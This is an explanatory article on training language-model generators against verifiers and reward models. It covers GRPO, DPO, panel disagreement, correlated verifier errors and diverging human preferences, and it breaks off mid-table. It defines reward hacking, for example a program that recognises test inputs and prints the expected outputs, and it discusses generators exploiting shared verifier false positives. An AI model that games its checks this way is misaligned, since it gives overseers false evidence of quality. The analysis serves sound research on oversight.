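# Training a generator on verifier disagreements, and the risk of optimising against the verifiers

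## What are generators and verifiers, and how does feedback change a generator?

A generator is a model that produces answers, code or text. A verifier is anything that scores, accepts or rejects a generator's output. It can be a program that compares the final answer with an answer key, a suite of software tests, a reward model (a model that predicts which outputs people would prefer), a language model acting as a judge, or a person. Developers of large language models use verifiers' verdicts to train their generators. In the simplest arrangement, the generator produces several outputs, a verifier scores them, and an update to the generator makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many of the methods come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does, and where the generator is usually called the "policy".

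Developers can also use several verifiers to judge the same output. Such a group is called a panel, or ensemble, and the spread of its scores or votes on one output is called its disagreement, or split. A split gives developers information that a single score lacks. They can respond, for instance, by giving the output less weight in training or by sending it to a reference reviewer (also called an oracle), a more expensive and more trusted judge. However, a mistake that all the verifiers make, called a shared error, causes no split, and training can push a generator towards such mistakes.

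### What verifiers compare an output with

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer, puts it in a standard form and tests whether it equals a reference answer, using string rules, numeric tolerances or symbolic algebra. An execution-based checker runs a program on a set of tests, or checks a formal proof with a system such as Lean. A model-based verifier is a language model that judges the response against a reference, and a process reward model similarly judges single steps of reasoning. All of these depend on a trusted answer key or test. Some newer rewards replace the key, for example with the majority vote among the generator's own answers, or replace the checker, for example with a judge that scores the response against a written rubric.

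A classic reward model learns from comparisons between outputs because people often find it much easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a scoring function r so that the probability of annotators preferring response a to response b is σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it. A constant offset between two reward models' scores is therefore not a disagreement about quality, and anyone who builds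 a panel of reward models has to remove such offsets first.

One training system can combine several kinds of verifier. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) describes a framework with a code executor, an answer matcher, a format checker and a reward model. The team prompts its model judge to write its own answer before comparing the two responses it is given.

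### Proxy reward and target quality

Target quality is how good an output is by the standard developers care about. They can rarely observe it directly, so training uses a proxy reward, which is the number the verifier returns. A false negative is a good output that the verifier rejects. For example, a checker that matches strings will reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", although the two are equal. A false positive is a bad output that the verifier accepts, such as a program that passes an incomplete set of tests but fails on the first unusual input.

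Whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the standard. Gupta and Joshi point out that accepting a correct answer at the end of a flawed argument is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but not if the designer wants only the answer. They also separate random errors, which depend on nothing in the response except whether it is correct, from systematic errors, which follow some other feature of the response, such as a keyword or a format. A generator cannot learn to trigger random errors, but a systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the generator can produce the feature that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

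Developers can estimate target quality by paying a reference reviewer to judge a sample of outputs. They can also evaluate outputs with a held-out panel, which is a set of verifiers they never use to train or select the generator.

### From a verdict to an update

The common training methods all take an output, work out which small changes to the model's parameters would make that output more likely, and multiply those changes by a coefficient before applying them. A positive coefficient makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a coefficient of zero means the output has no effect on the model. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and in how a verdict sets the coefficient.

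GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, sets it by comparison within a group. For each prompt the current generator samples G outputs, and the verifier gives each one a reward. The method then computes an advantage for output i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of all G rewards in the group. If a verifier passes one output of four, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43, so the accepted output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If three of the four pass, each accepted output has an advantage of 0.58 and the single failure has −1.73. A rare success is therefore reinforced much more strongly than a common one. If all four pass or all four fail, every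 advantage is zero and the rewards from that prompt do not change the generator.

The update raises the probability of outputs with positive advantages and lowers that of the others, within two limits. The method clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to move far on one batch of samples. It also subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the generator and a reference model, usually a copy from an earlier point in training. KL divergence is the average, over the generator's own outputs, of log(p/p₀), where p is the output's probability under the generator and p₀ its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the generator may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.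 Over runs of thousands of steps, however, the DeepSeek-AI Team periodically replaced their reference model with the latest generator, so their penalty limited recent changes to the generator more than its total change.

An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also needs a value model, a second network of similar size that predicts the reward to come. GRPO doesn't need one because it uses the group average as its baseline. However, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a separate work with the same title as the statisticians' survey, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt, because an output's advantage depends entirely on the other outputs in its group. DeepSeek's first experiments drew 64 samples for each question. The calculation doesn't distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones, and Gupta and Joshi stress that GRPO amplifies whatever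 the verifier accepts, including false positives.

Preference training with DPO (direct preference optimisation) removes the separate reward model. Its data are pairs of outputs to the same prompt, a preferred output a and a rejected output b. The derivation starts from the goal just described, high reward minus τ times the KL divergence, where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator that best meets this goal satisfies r(y) = τ · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a term that is the same for every output to the prompt. In the formula for pairwise preferences that term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the pairs:

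loss = −log σ( τ · [ log(p(a)/p₀(a)) − log(p(b)/p₀(b)) ] )

Minimising this loss widens the generator's preference for a over b, relative to the reference model. The updates are large while the generator ranks the pair wrongly and shrink once it ranks them correctly. People or verifiers can supply the pairs, for instance by matching an answer that passed a verifier's check with one that failed. Basic DPO uses only the order of the two outputs, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 produce the same training pair as 0.6 and 0.5. Any disagreement between verifiers behind those scores is also lost unless developers record it and weight the pair accordingly.

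A simpler method is fine-tuning on accepted samples, also called rejection sampling. The generator writes several outputs per prompt, and developers discard those the verifier rejects and train the generator to imitate the rest. Every accepted output gets the same coefficient and rejected outputs get zero, so training doesn't directly make rejected outputs less likely. If the verifier gives graded scores, developers can instead draw K outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-K. This also works without training, to choose which answer to show a user. On two mathematics benchmarks, DeepSeek's researchers found that GRPO outperformed fine-tuning on accepted samples, even when the fine-tuning used fresh outputs throughout, and they attributed this to GRPO's graded rewards and penalties.

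The same researchers found that, in a model with seven billion parameters, GRPO raised the accuracy of a majority vote over K answers, but not the chance that at least one of the K was right. They concluded that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding much basic ability. They suspected that their narrow set of questions and simple sampling method were partly responsible, so the result does not show that feedback can never do more.

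Revision after a critique does not change the generator's parameters. The generator writes a draft, a verifier returns comments or a list of failed tests, and the generator writes a new draft with the first draft and the feedback in its input. The effect lasts only as long as that text stays in the input. It becomes permanent if developers later train the generator on the revised drafts, and the verifier's mistakes then enter the training data along with its good advice.

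### Online and offline updating

In online updating, the generator learns from verdicts on outputs it has just produced. Offline updating uses a fixed set of past verdicts, often on outputs from an earlier version of the model. GRPO is an online method. DPO and fine-tuning on accepted samples are offline in their basic forms, though developers can run either online by sampling and judging new outputs during training.

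DeepSeek's researchers compared the online and offline forms of fine-tuning on accepted samples, using a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The two performed about equally early in training, but later the online form did clearly better. That makes sense, since by then the offline form's fixed data came from a model that no longer resembled the one being trained.

Online updating also changes the outputs that the verifier judges, because each round of verdicts shifts what the generator produces next. A verifier that performed well on a fixed test set may therefore face kinds of output that the test set didn't contain. Almost all the error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected come from fixed sets of outputs, and they warn that such audits may understate how often a generator in training finds an exploitable error. Offline updating avoids this feedback loop while the data stay fixed, but the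 generator still learns from any mistakes in the recorded verdicts.

### Goodhart's law, reward hacking and overoptimisation

The general warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England, among them Charles Goodhart, found an apparently stable statistical relation between the demand for money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank cited this as one argument for dropping direct controls on credit. Within a couple of years, the relation for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, had broken down. Goodhart noticed that in other developed countries too, the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had adopted. In a paper for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, he wrote, half in jest, that a pattern economists have found in the data "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start to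 use it for control.

The familiar wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was adapting a line by Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. Her example was examinations, where the more good results are expected, the less they distinguish one candidate from another. Goodhart's "will tend to" suits the training of generators better than Strathern's wording, because a proxy reward can be a useful target for a long time before it fails.

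Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in a way the designers would not endorse. For example, a program might recognise the inputs in a test suite and print the expected results without solving the problem. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which proxy reward still rises while target quality falls. Either can happen without the other. A generator may hack its reward on a few prompts while its work improves on average, and average quality may fall because of many slight distortions that a reader would not call tricks.

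### Four answers and three verifiers

An invented example shows how a panel's scores can relate to target quality. Three verifiers score four answers to one prompt from 0 to 1. The last column gives each answer's true quality, which developers would not normally know.

| Answer | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 | Verifier 3 | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
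| 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The verifiers agree on Answer 1, and their scores are correct. Answer 2 is very good but uses unusual notation, which the third verifier misreads, so the verifiers disagree because the third gives it too low a score. Answer 3 is poor but has a feature that the first verifier overrates, so they disagree because the first gives it too high a score. Answer 4 is weak but full of confident citations, which all three verifiers overvalue, so they agree on a score far above the answer's true quality.

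## What does a split between verifiers measure, and what does it miss?

The four answers illustrate that a split measures the errors on which verifiers differ and misses any error they all make, such as the one on Answer 4. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this for panels that give numerical scores in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, and work out what follows when developers select outputs by the panel's average.

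### The two parts of an error

Suppose J verifiers score one output on a common scale. Verifier j's score is q + eⱼ, where q is the target quality and eⱼ is that verifier's error. The panel's average score is q + ē, where ē is the average of the J errors. Subtracting the average from verifier j's score leaves eⱼ − ē, which doesn't depend on quality or on any error common to all the verifiers. Disagreement is the average of the squares of these J differences.

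Now assume that every verifier's error has an average of zero over the possible answers to a prompt and the same variance s², and that the average correlation between two verifiers' errors is r (a correlation here, not a reward). The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For J errors that means J terms of s² and J(J − 1) terms that average r·s². Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the panel's average:

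variance of ē = s² · (1/J + r(J − 1)/J)

Disagreement equals the average squared error minus the square of the average error, so its expected value is s² minus the variance just found:

expected disagreement = s² · (1 − r)(J − 1)/J

The error variance of the average and the expected disagreement add up to s², so among panels with equally accurate members, those that disagree more have a more accurate average. For nine verifiers with s² = 1 and uncorrelated errors, the error variance of the average is 0.11 and the expected disagreement is 0.89. If r is 0.4375 instead, both are 0.5. The uncorrelated panel has larger splits but less than a quarter of the other's error variance, so a developer who took splits as a sign of a bad panel would choose the less accurate one.

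The extra error comes from the part that the verifiers share. Suppose each verifier's error is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all verifiers and uⱼ is specific to verifier j. At r = 0.4375, c has a variance of 0.4375 and each uⱼ has a variance of 0.5625. Averaging nine verifiers reduces the individual part to 0.0625 but doesn't reduce the shared part, so the total variance is 0.5. With a thousand verifiers of the same kind, it would still be above 0.4375.

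Disagreement can also come from offsets that don't affect which answer is selected. One verifier may be lenient towards every answer to a particular prompt, which widens the split without changing which answer has the highest average. Afrin and Shihab point out that putting all verifiers on a common scale across prompts does not remove such offsets.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

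No number of scores can expose an error that all the verifiers share. Suppose they all give higher scores to longer answers. This could be because longer answers are better, or because the verifiers all overrate length when it makes no difference to quality, and the scores would be the same in either case.

The proof generalises this. Let h be any quantity that varies from answer to answer and averages zero, such as a bonus for length. If we replace the quality q by q + h and each verifier's error eⱼ by eⱼ − h, every score is (q + h) + (eⱼ − h) = q + eⱼ, as before. The differences eⱼ − ē also stay the same, since h is subtracted from every error equally, but the average error changes from ē to ē − h. Two situations with different shared errors can therefore produce identical scores and identical splits, however many outputs the panel judges. To tell them apart, developers need either evidence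 about quality from outside the panel or an assumption that rules one of them out.

### What selection does with the remaining error

When developers use best-of-K with a panel, they keep the output with the highest average score, and this winner tends to be one that the panel overrates. Afrin and Shihab bound the effect. Leaving aside offsets that are constant within a prompt, the expected overstatement, meaning the winner's average score minus its true quality, is at most

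√(2v · log K)

where v is the error variance of the average and log is the natural logarithm. The bound assumes that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v.

The winner's error cannot exceed the largest error among the K outputs. For any positive number λ, the expected value of that largest error is at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This expression is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives the bound. The winner also scores at least as high as the truly best output, so the quality lost by choosing the winner cannot exceed the winner's error minus the best output's error. The expected loss is at most twice the bound above.

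| Panel (s² = 1) | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Bound at K = 16 | Bound at K = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine verifiers, r = 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 1.11 |
| Nine verifiers, r = 0.4375 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 2.35 |
| One verifier | 1.00 | 0 | 2.35 | 3.33 |

The bounds are in units of a single verifier's typical error. The correlated panel at K = 256 has the same bound as one verifier at K = 16, so a larger search can cancel the panel's protection. Search also has diminishing returns, since going from 16 outputs to 256 raises each bound by only 41%.

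These are upper bounds, and actual overstatement may be well below them. Across the 120 settings that Afrin and Shihab simulated with normally distributed errors, average overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds also hold for a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the error distribution stays within the same limits at every step. Training a generator against the panel may break that condition, because it can move the generator towards outputs on which the verifiers are less reliable.

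### Measuring shared error with outside judges

The panel's own scores cannot reveal a shared error, so developers need a separate estimate of quality, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A common choice is a stronger model. But the anchor makes mistakes too. When it underrates an output, every verifier appears to overrate that output by the same amount, which looks exactly like a shared error. If the panel's average score has a true error variance of 0.5 and the anchor's error variance is 0.3, the audit will measure 0.8. The anchor's mistakes do not change how much the verifiers disagree, so disagreement cannot be used to detect them.

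Using two anchors fixes this. The panel's error ē is measured as ē − η₁ against the first anchor and ē − η₂ against the second, where η₁ and η₂ are the anchors' own errors. The covariance of these two measurements equals the variance of ē, as long as the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the panel's errors. In a simulation where the true value was 0.625, the estimate stayed within 0.002 of it at every level of anchor noise.

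That independence is hard to secure. Afrin and Shihab think the method is most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out model judge. When they compared two held-out judges from different model families, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one judge was a poor measure of quality there.

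Their tests on real models are small. The main one used five reward models, 120 test prompts and a generator with 360 million parameters that solved only 3% of the mathematics problems. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single verifier (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overstated quality less. More elaborate ways of combining scores did not pick correct answers detectably more often than the plain average. The method for certifying a panel's error variance gave no useful limit with 80 pairs of answers, and the researchers estimate that it would need about 100,000. A pilot that trained a generator was too small to be conclusive. The algebra does not depend on these experiments, but other studies are needed to show how much error real verifiers share.

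### How many votes real panels provide

Survey statisticians have long used a formula for the effective size of a sample whose members resemble one another. Applied to a panel, it gives

effective votes = J / (1 + (J − 1)r)

and the error variance of the average is s² divided by this number. The correlated panel in the table has exactly two effective votes.

A real panel can be worth far fewer independent votes than it has judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about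 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the panel, though identifying that judge requires the correct labels.

Hard items explain little of the overlap in the judges' errors, at least if difficulty for people is a fair guide to difficulty for models. Kohli simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones at each level of human disagreement but otherwise made independent errors, and their majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Some of the models' apparent errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel still had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, a set of paired responses with fixed correct choices. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

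Choosing judges from different companies helped little in Kohli's panel. Pairs from the same family had error correlations of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may differ for newer models.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company made more similar errors. More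 accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where they knew it, architecture.

Verifiers can also share errors with the generator. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer as the generator is likely to accept it, and Kim and colleagues found that models used in place of an answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect directly in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They needed a measure of similarity that accuracy does not distort, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

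Nine judges then marked free-text answers from other models without seeing an answer key. Even after controlling for true accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. If every verifier on a panel resembles the generator, the panel will tend to accept the generator's characteristic mistakes without a split.

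### An older test with independently written programs

Software engineers met the same problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on only one in a million. Some proposed testing two versions against each other on many inputs and treating agreement as proof of correctness, much as developers do when they accept whatever a panel of verifiers agrees on.

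To test the assumption, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program. The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a version they had strong reasons to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, but on some inputs eight programs failed together.

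Knight and Leveson rejected, at the 99% confidence level, the hypothesis that separately written versions of a program fail independently, "for the particular problem that was programmed" (quoted on the engineer Jack Ganssle's blog). Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. They attributed the joint failures to some parts of a problem being harder than others and leading people to similar mistakes, even when they work separately. The same could be true of a panel of verifiers with entirely different training data. Whether failures are independent has become a practical question again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to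 produce.

### When a split does point to an error

Splits are still useful for finding errors. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were correct. On the other 681 items, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. By these figures, the panel made about 280 errors, about 251 on split items and 29 on unanimous ones. A reviewer who checked every split item would have found about nine in ten of the errors, but would have had to read about two-thirds of the items.

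This does not contradict the earlier formulas, which compare panels whose members have the same error variance. Within a single panel, the verifiers' individual errors are larger on outputs that are harder to judge, which increases both the split and the error of the average. With nine verifiers, each extra unit of individual variance adds 0.89 to the expected disagreement but only 0.11 to the error variance of the average. A contested majority vote is more informative, because when the judges divide five to four, one changed vote reverses the verdict.

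A split between just two models can also help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read a generator's answer and measured how improbable it found the words. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), their score is

exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(token) )

where p(token) is the probability the second model gives to each token after reading the prompt and the answer so far. The second model doesn't have to write anything, so the check is cheap. Its purpose is to catch confident errors, which the generator's own uncertainty cannot reveal.

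The researchers judged the score by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one, where guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score averaged 0.73 across pairs of models, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. In the most striking pair they report, the figures were 0.90 and 0.50. On school mathematics, the pairs they highlight scored between 0.65 and 0.70. On TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, the generator's own uncertainty did better than the score for some pairs. The second model did not need to be much stronger than the generator on MMLU. The researchers take this as a sign that a different architecture matters more than greater ability.

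The method works only if the second model does not share the generator's mistake. If both have learned the same false date, the second model will assign that date a high probability and the score will be low. The experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters, and none of the generators had been trained to lower the score. Kohli's figure of nine errors in ten also comes from a fixed set of items, so it may not hold when developers select or train on a panel's approval. Outputs that all the verifiers overrate then become more common, and the share of errors that split the verifiers may fall.

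### Estimating accuracy from patterns of agreement

Under a strong enough assumption, agreement between verifiers can show how accurate each one is, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) presented the classic method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when the true facts are unknown. According to the documentation for the statistics package Stan, the model has three kinds of unknown: the true category of each item, how common each category is, and the probabilities of each rater's responses to items of each category. The algorithm alternates between estimating the true categories from the current error rates and re-estimating the error rates from those categories, until the estimates settle.

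A small invented case shows why this can work. Three verifiers give yes-or-no verdicts and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. Once we know whether an output is good, one verifier's mistake tells us nothing about the others'. Verifiers 1 and 2 then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of outputs. The other two pairs agree on 66% and 62%. Now suppose that we know only these three rates. Write dᵢ for twice verifier i's accuracy minus one. Twice the agreement rate of a pair, minus one, equals the product of their two values of d, so

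d₁d₂ = 0.48,  d₁d₃ = 0.32,  d₂d₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives d₁² = 0.64. If the verifiers are better than chance, d₁ is 0.8 and verifier 1's accuracy is 90%. The other two accuracies follow in the same way.

The calculation assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the truth is known. Suppose verifiers 2 and 3 share some errors, so that they agree on 75% of outputs instead of 62%, while their accuracies stay the same. The same equations now put verifier 1 at 78%, verifier 2 at 93% and verifier 3 at 79%. Verifier 1, the best of the three, appears to be the worst because the other two agree when they make the same mistake. Torrance (1994), in a master's thesis on evaluating medical tests, likewise found that such methods underestimate the error rates of dependent observers and overestimate those of independent ones. She considered the methods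 most dangerous when the condition is rare and false positives are common. For verifiers, that would mean hard prompts on which few outputs are good and many bad ones pass.

In Kohli's results for language models, Dawid and Skene's method was slightly less accurate than a simple majority vote on the main dataset (70.7% of items correct, against 72.0%) and slightly more accurate on another (89.5%, against 88.7%).

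A more recent system gained much more from the same idea. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, which combines reward models and model judges to choose among repeated answers to a question. Weaver converts their scores to yes-or-no votes, drops the least useful verifiers, and estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree. It gets the overall share of good answers from correct labels for about 1% of the data. Across several reasoning and mathematics tasks, Weaver did 17.1% better than choosing by a plain average of the scores, and 13.5% better than choosing the most common answer.

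Weaver's model also assumes that verifiers' errors are independent once the truth is known, but findings by Kohli and by Kim and colleagues make this doubtful for most panels. Weaver may succeed anyway because its verifiers differ so much in quality. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used single verifiers to select answers, success rates varied by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so even rough weights improve on equal ones. Kohli's judges were much closer in accuracy, which left less to gain from weighting. Weights can only change how much each verifier counts. All three verifiers scored Answer 4 at 0.8, so every weighted average of their scores is also 0.8.

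## When do reviewers split for reasons other than error?

An output often has no single true quality, so two verifiers can score it differently without either being wrong. The formulas for disagreement rule this out, because they assume that every output has one true quality. Suppose a user asks a generator to sort a list of names, and two verifiers disagree about the result. One verifier may have misread the list, or may be noisy, accepting the answer on one run and rejecting it on the next. The request may be ambiguous, because the user didn't say whether to sort by first name or surname. Or the verifiers may apply different standards, as when one wants a bare list and the other an explanation, or when one judges by a written rubric and the other doesn't.

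| Cause of the split | What developers can check | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| A verifier's mistake | Whether its reasons survive a careful check | Correct the verdict or the verifier |
| Random noise in one verifier | Whether it repeats its verdict on the same output | Judge again and average |
| An ambiguous task | Whether each verdict fits a reasonable reading of the prompt | Clarify the prompt, or train the generator to ask |
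| Different standards or values | Whether the split persists once the facts and the task are clear | Keep several acceptable answers, or choose a standard openly |

Developers can do harm if they misjudge why reviewers disagree. If they treat a mistake as noise and repeat the judgement, they get the same wrong verdict with more confidence. If they treat it as a difference in values, they may keep a false answer as one of several acceptable ones. Treating noise as a difference in values preserves viewpoints that nobody holds. Treating ambiguity as a mistake teaches the generator to guess at one reading of an unclear request. Developers who correct a verifier for applying a different standard impose the majority's standard, believing they have removed an error.

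### Checking for noise and mistakes

Noise is the easiest cause to test for, because developers only have to run the verifier again. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran language-model judges three times on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Even the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Noise of this size affects which output is selected. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had one judge score eight successive versions of each of 39 tables three times. The top-scoring versions were the same in all three rounds for only 41% of the tables.

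Averaging a judge's scores over repeated runs removes noise but not consistent bias, so it "sharpens a biased estimate" (*LLM Judges as Raters*, 2026). In that audit of essay scoring, random sampling of the judges' words accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between repeated runs, but turning sampling off hardly changed how severe each of the 11 judges was on average.

To correct a mistake, developers need a better source of judgement than the verdict they are replacing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a system that reverses a preference label when reward models dispute it. People agreed with 92% of the reversals when two strong reward models worked together, but with only 57% or 61% when the system used a single older reward model, which means that many of those reversals introduced new errors.

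Asking annotators for reasons is another way to separate mistakes from valid differences. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label the same kind of sentence pairs as Kohli's judges and explain every label. In a second round, the annotators judged whether each explanation justified its label. Conflicting labels are valid variation if each has a sound explanation, and a label without one is probably an error. GPT-4 was the best automatic system at finding the errors but did worse than people. Without such explanations, a split is hard to interpret. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, concedes that a two-to-one vote in its data may mean only that one annotator misread the post.

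### Why people prefer different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared pairs of chatbot responses. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In MultiPref 39% of the pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2 24% did. The team identified ten causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each.

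| Cause of diverging preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mainly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
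| Error in a response | 14% | 24% |

A split can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits reflect raters' individual preferences rather than mistakes. The table supports this only in part. The three researchers agreed only moderately on the causes, and their list has no category for a rater who would choose differently on another day. Some of the splits they attributed to length may be noise between two responses that happen to differ in length. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that many recorded choices express no real preference, in which case there is no difference in values to preserve.

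Standard reward models largely fail to detect such splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict helpfulness ratings. Its scores for two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, and by 1.34 when raters strongly preferred opposite responses. The researchers then tried to find contested pairs by looking for small gaps between scores. Across eight tests of ordinary reward models, this method ranked a contested pair above an uncontested one between 40% and 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's didn't help. Reward models that predicted a distribution of ratings for each response reached between 55% and 65%, and one of these designs also predicted preferences as accurately as the ordinary models.

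On MultiPref, a language-model judge picked a winner about as often in contested pairs (74%) as in uncontested ones (73%). When one response complied with a request and the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better, the judge chose compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%. On unclear prompts, a judge gave 8.48 points out of 10 to responses that covered several readings but only 6.94 to those that asked for clarification. Training a generator on these scores would discourage it from asking for clarification, even though that is an appropriate response to ambiguity.

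### How pooling turns preferences into a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what a reward model learns from the combined choices of raters who want different things. Hidden context is the paper's term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which criterion they had in mind. The paper proves that, with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory that scores each answer by the average probability that a rater will choose it over another answer. The result assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers.

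Fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, apart from a small technical correction. An answer with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as the observed rates.

In an invented example, answer A explains how vaccines work in two sentences, B in a full page and C in one paragraph. Half the raters like short answers and half like detail. Each group slightly prefers its favourite to C and strongly prefers C to the other group's favourite.

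| Comparison | Raters who like short answers | Raters who like detail | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen over B | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| A chosen over C | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| B chosen over C | 5% | 60% | 32.5% |

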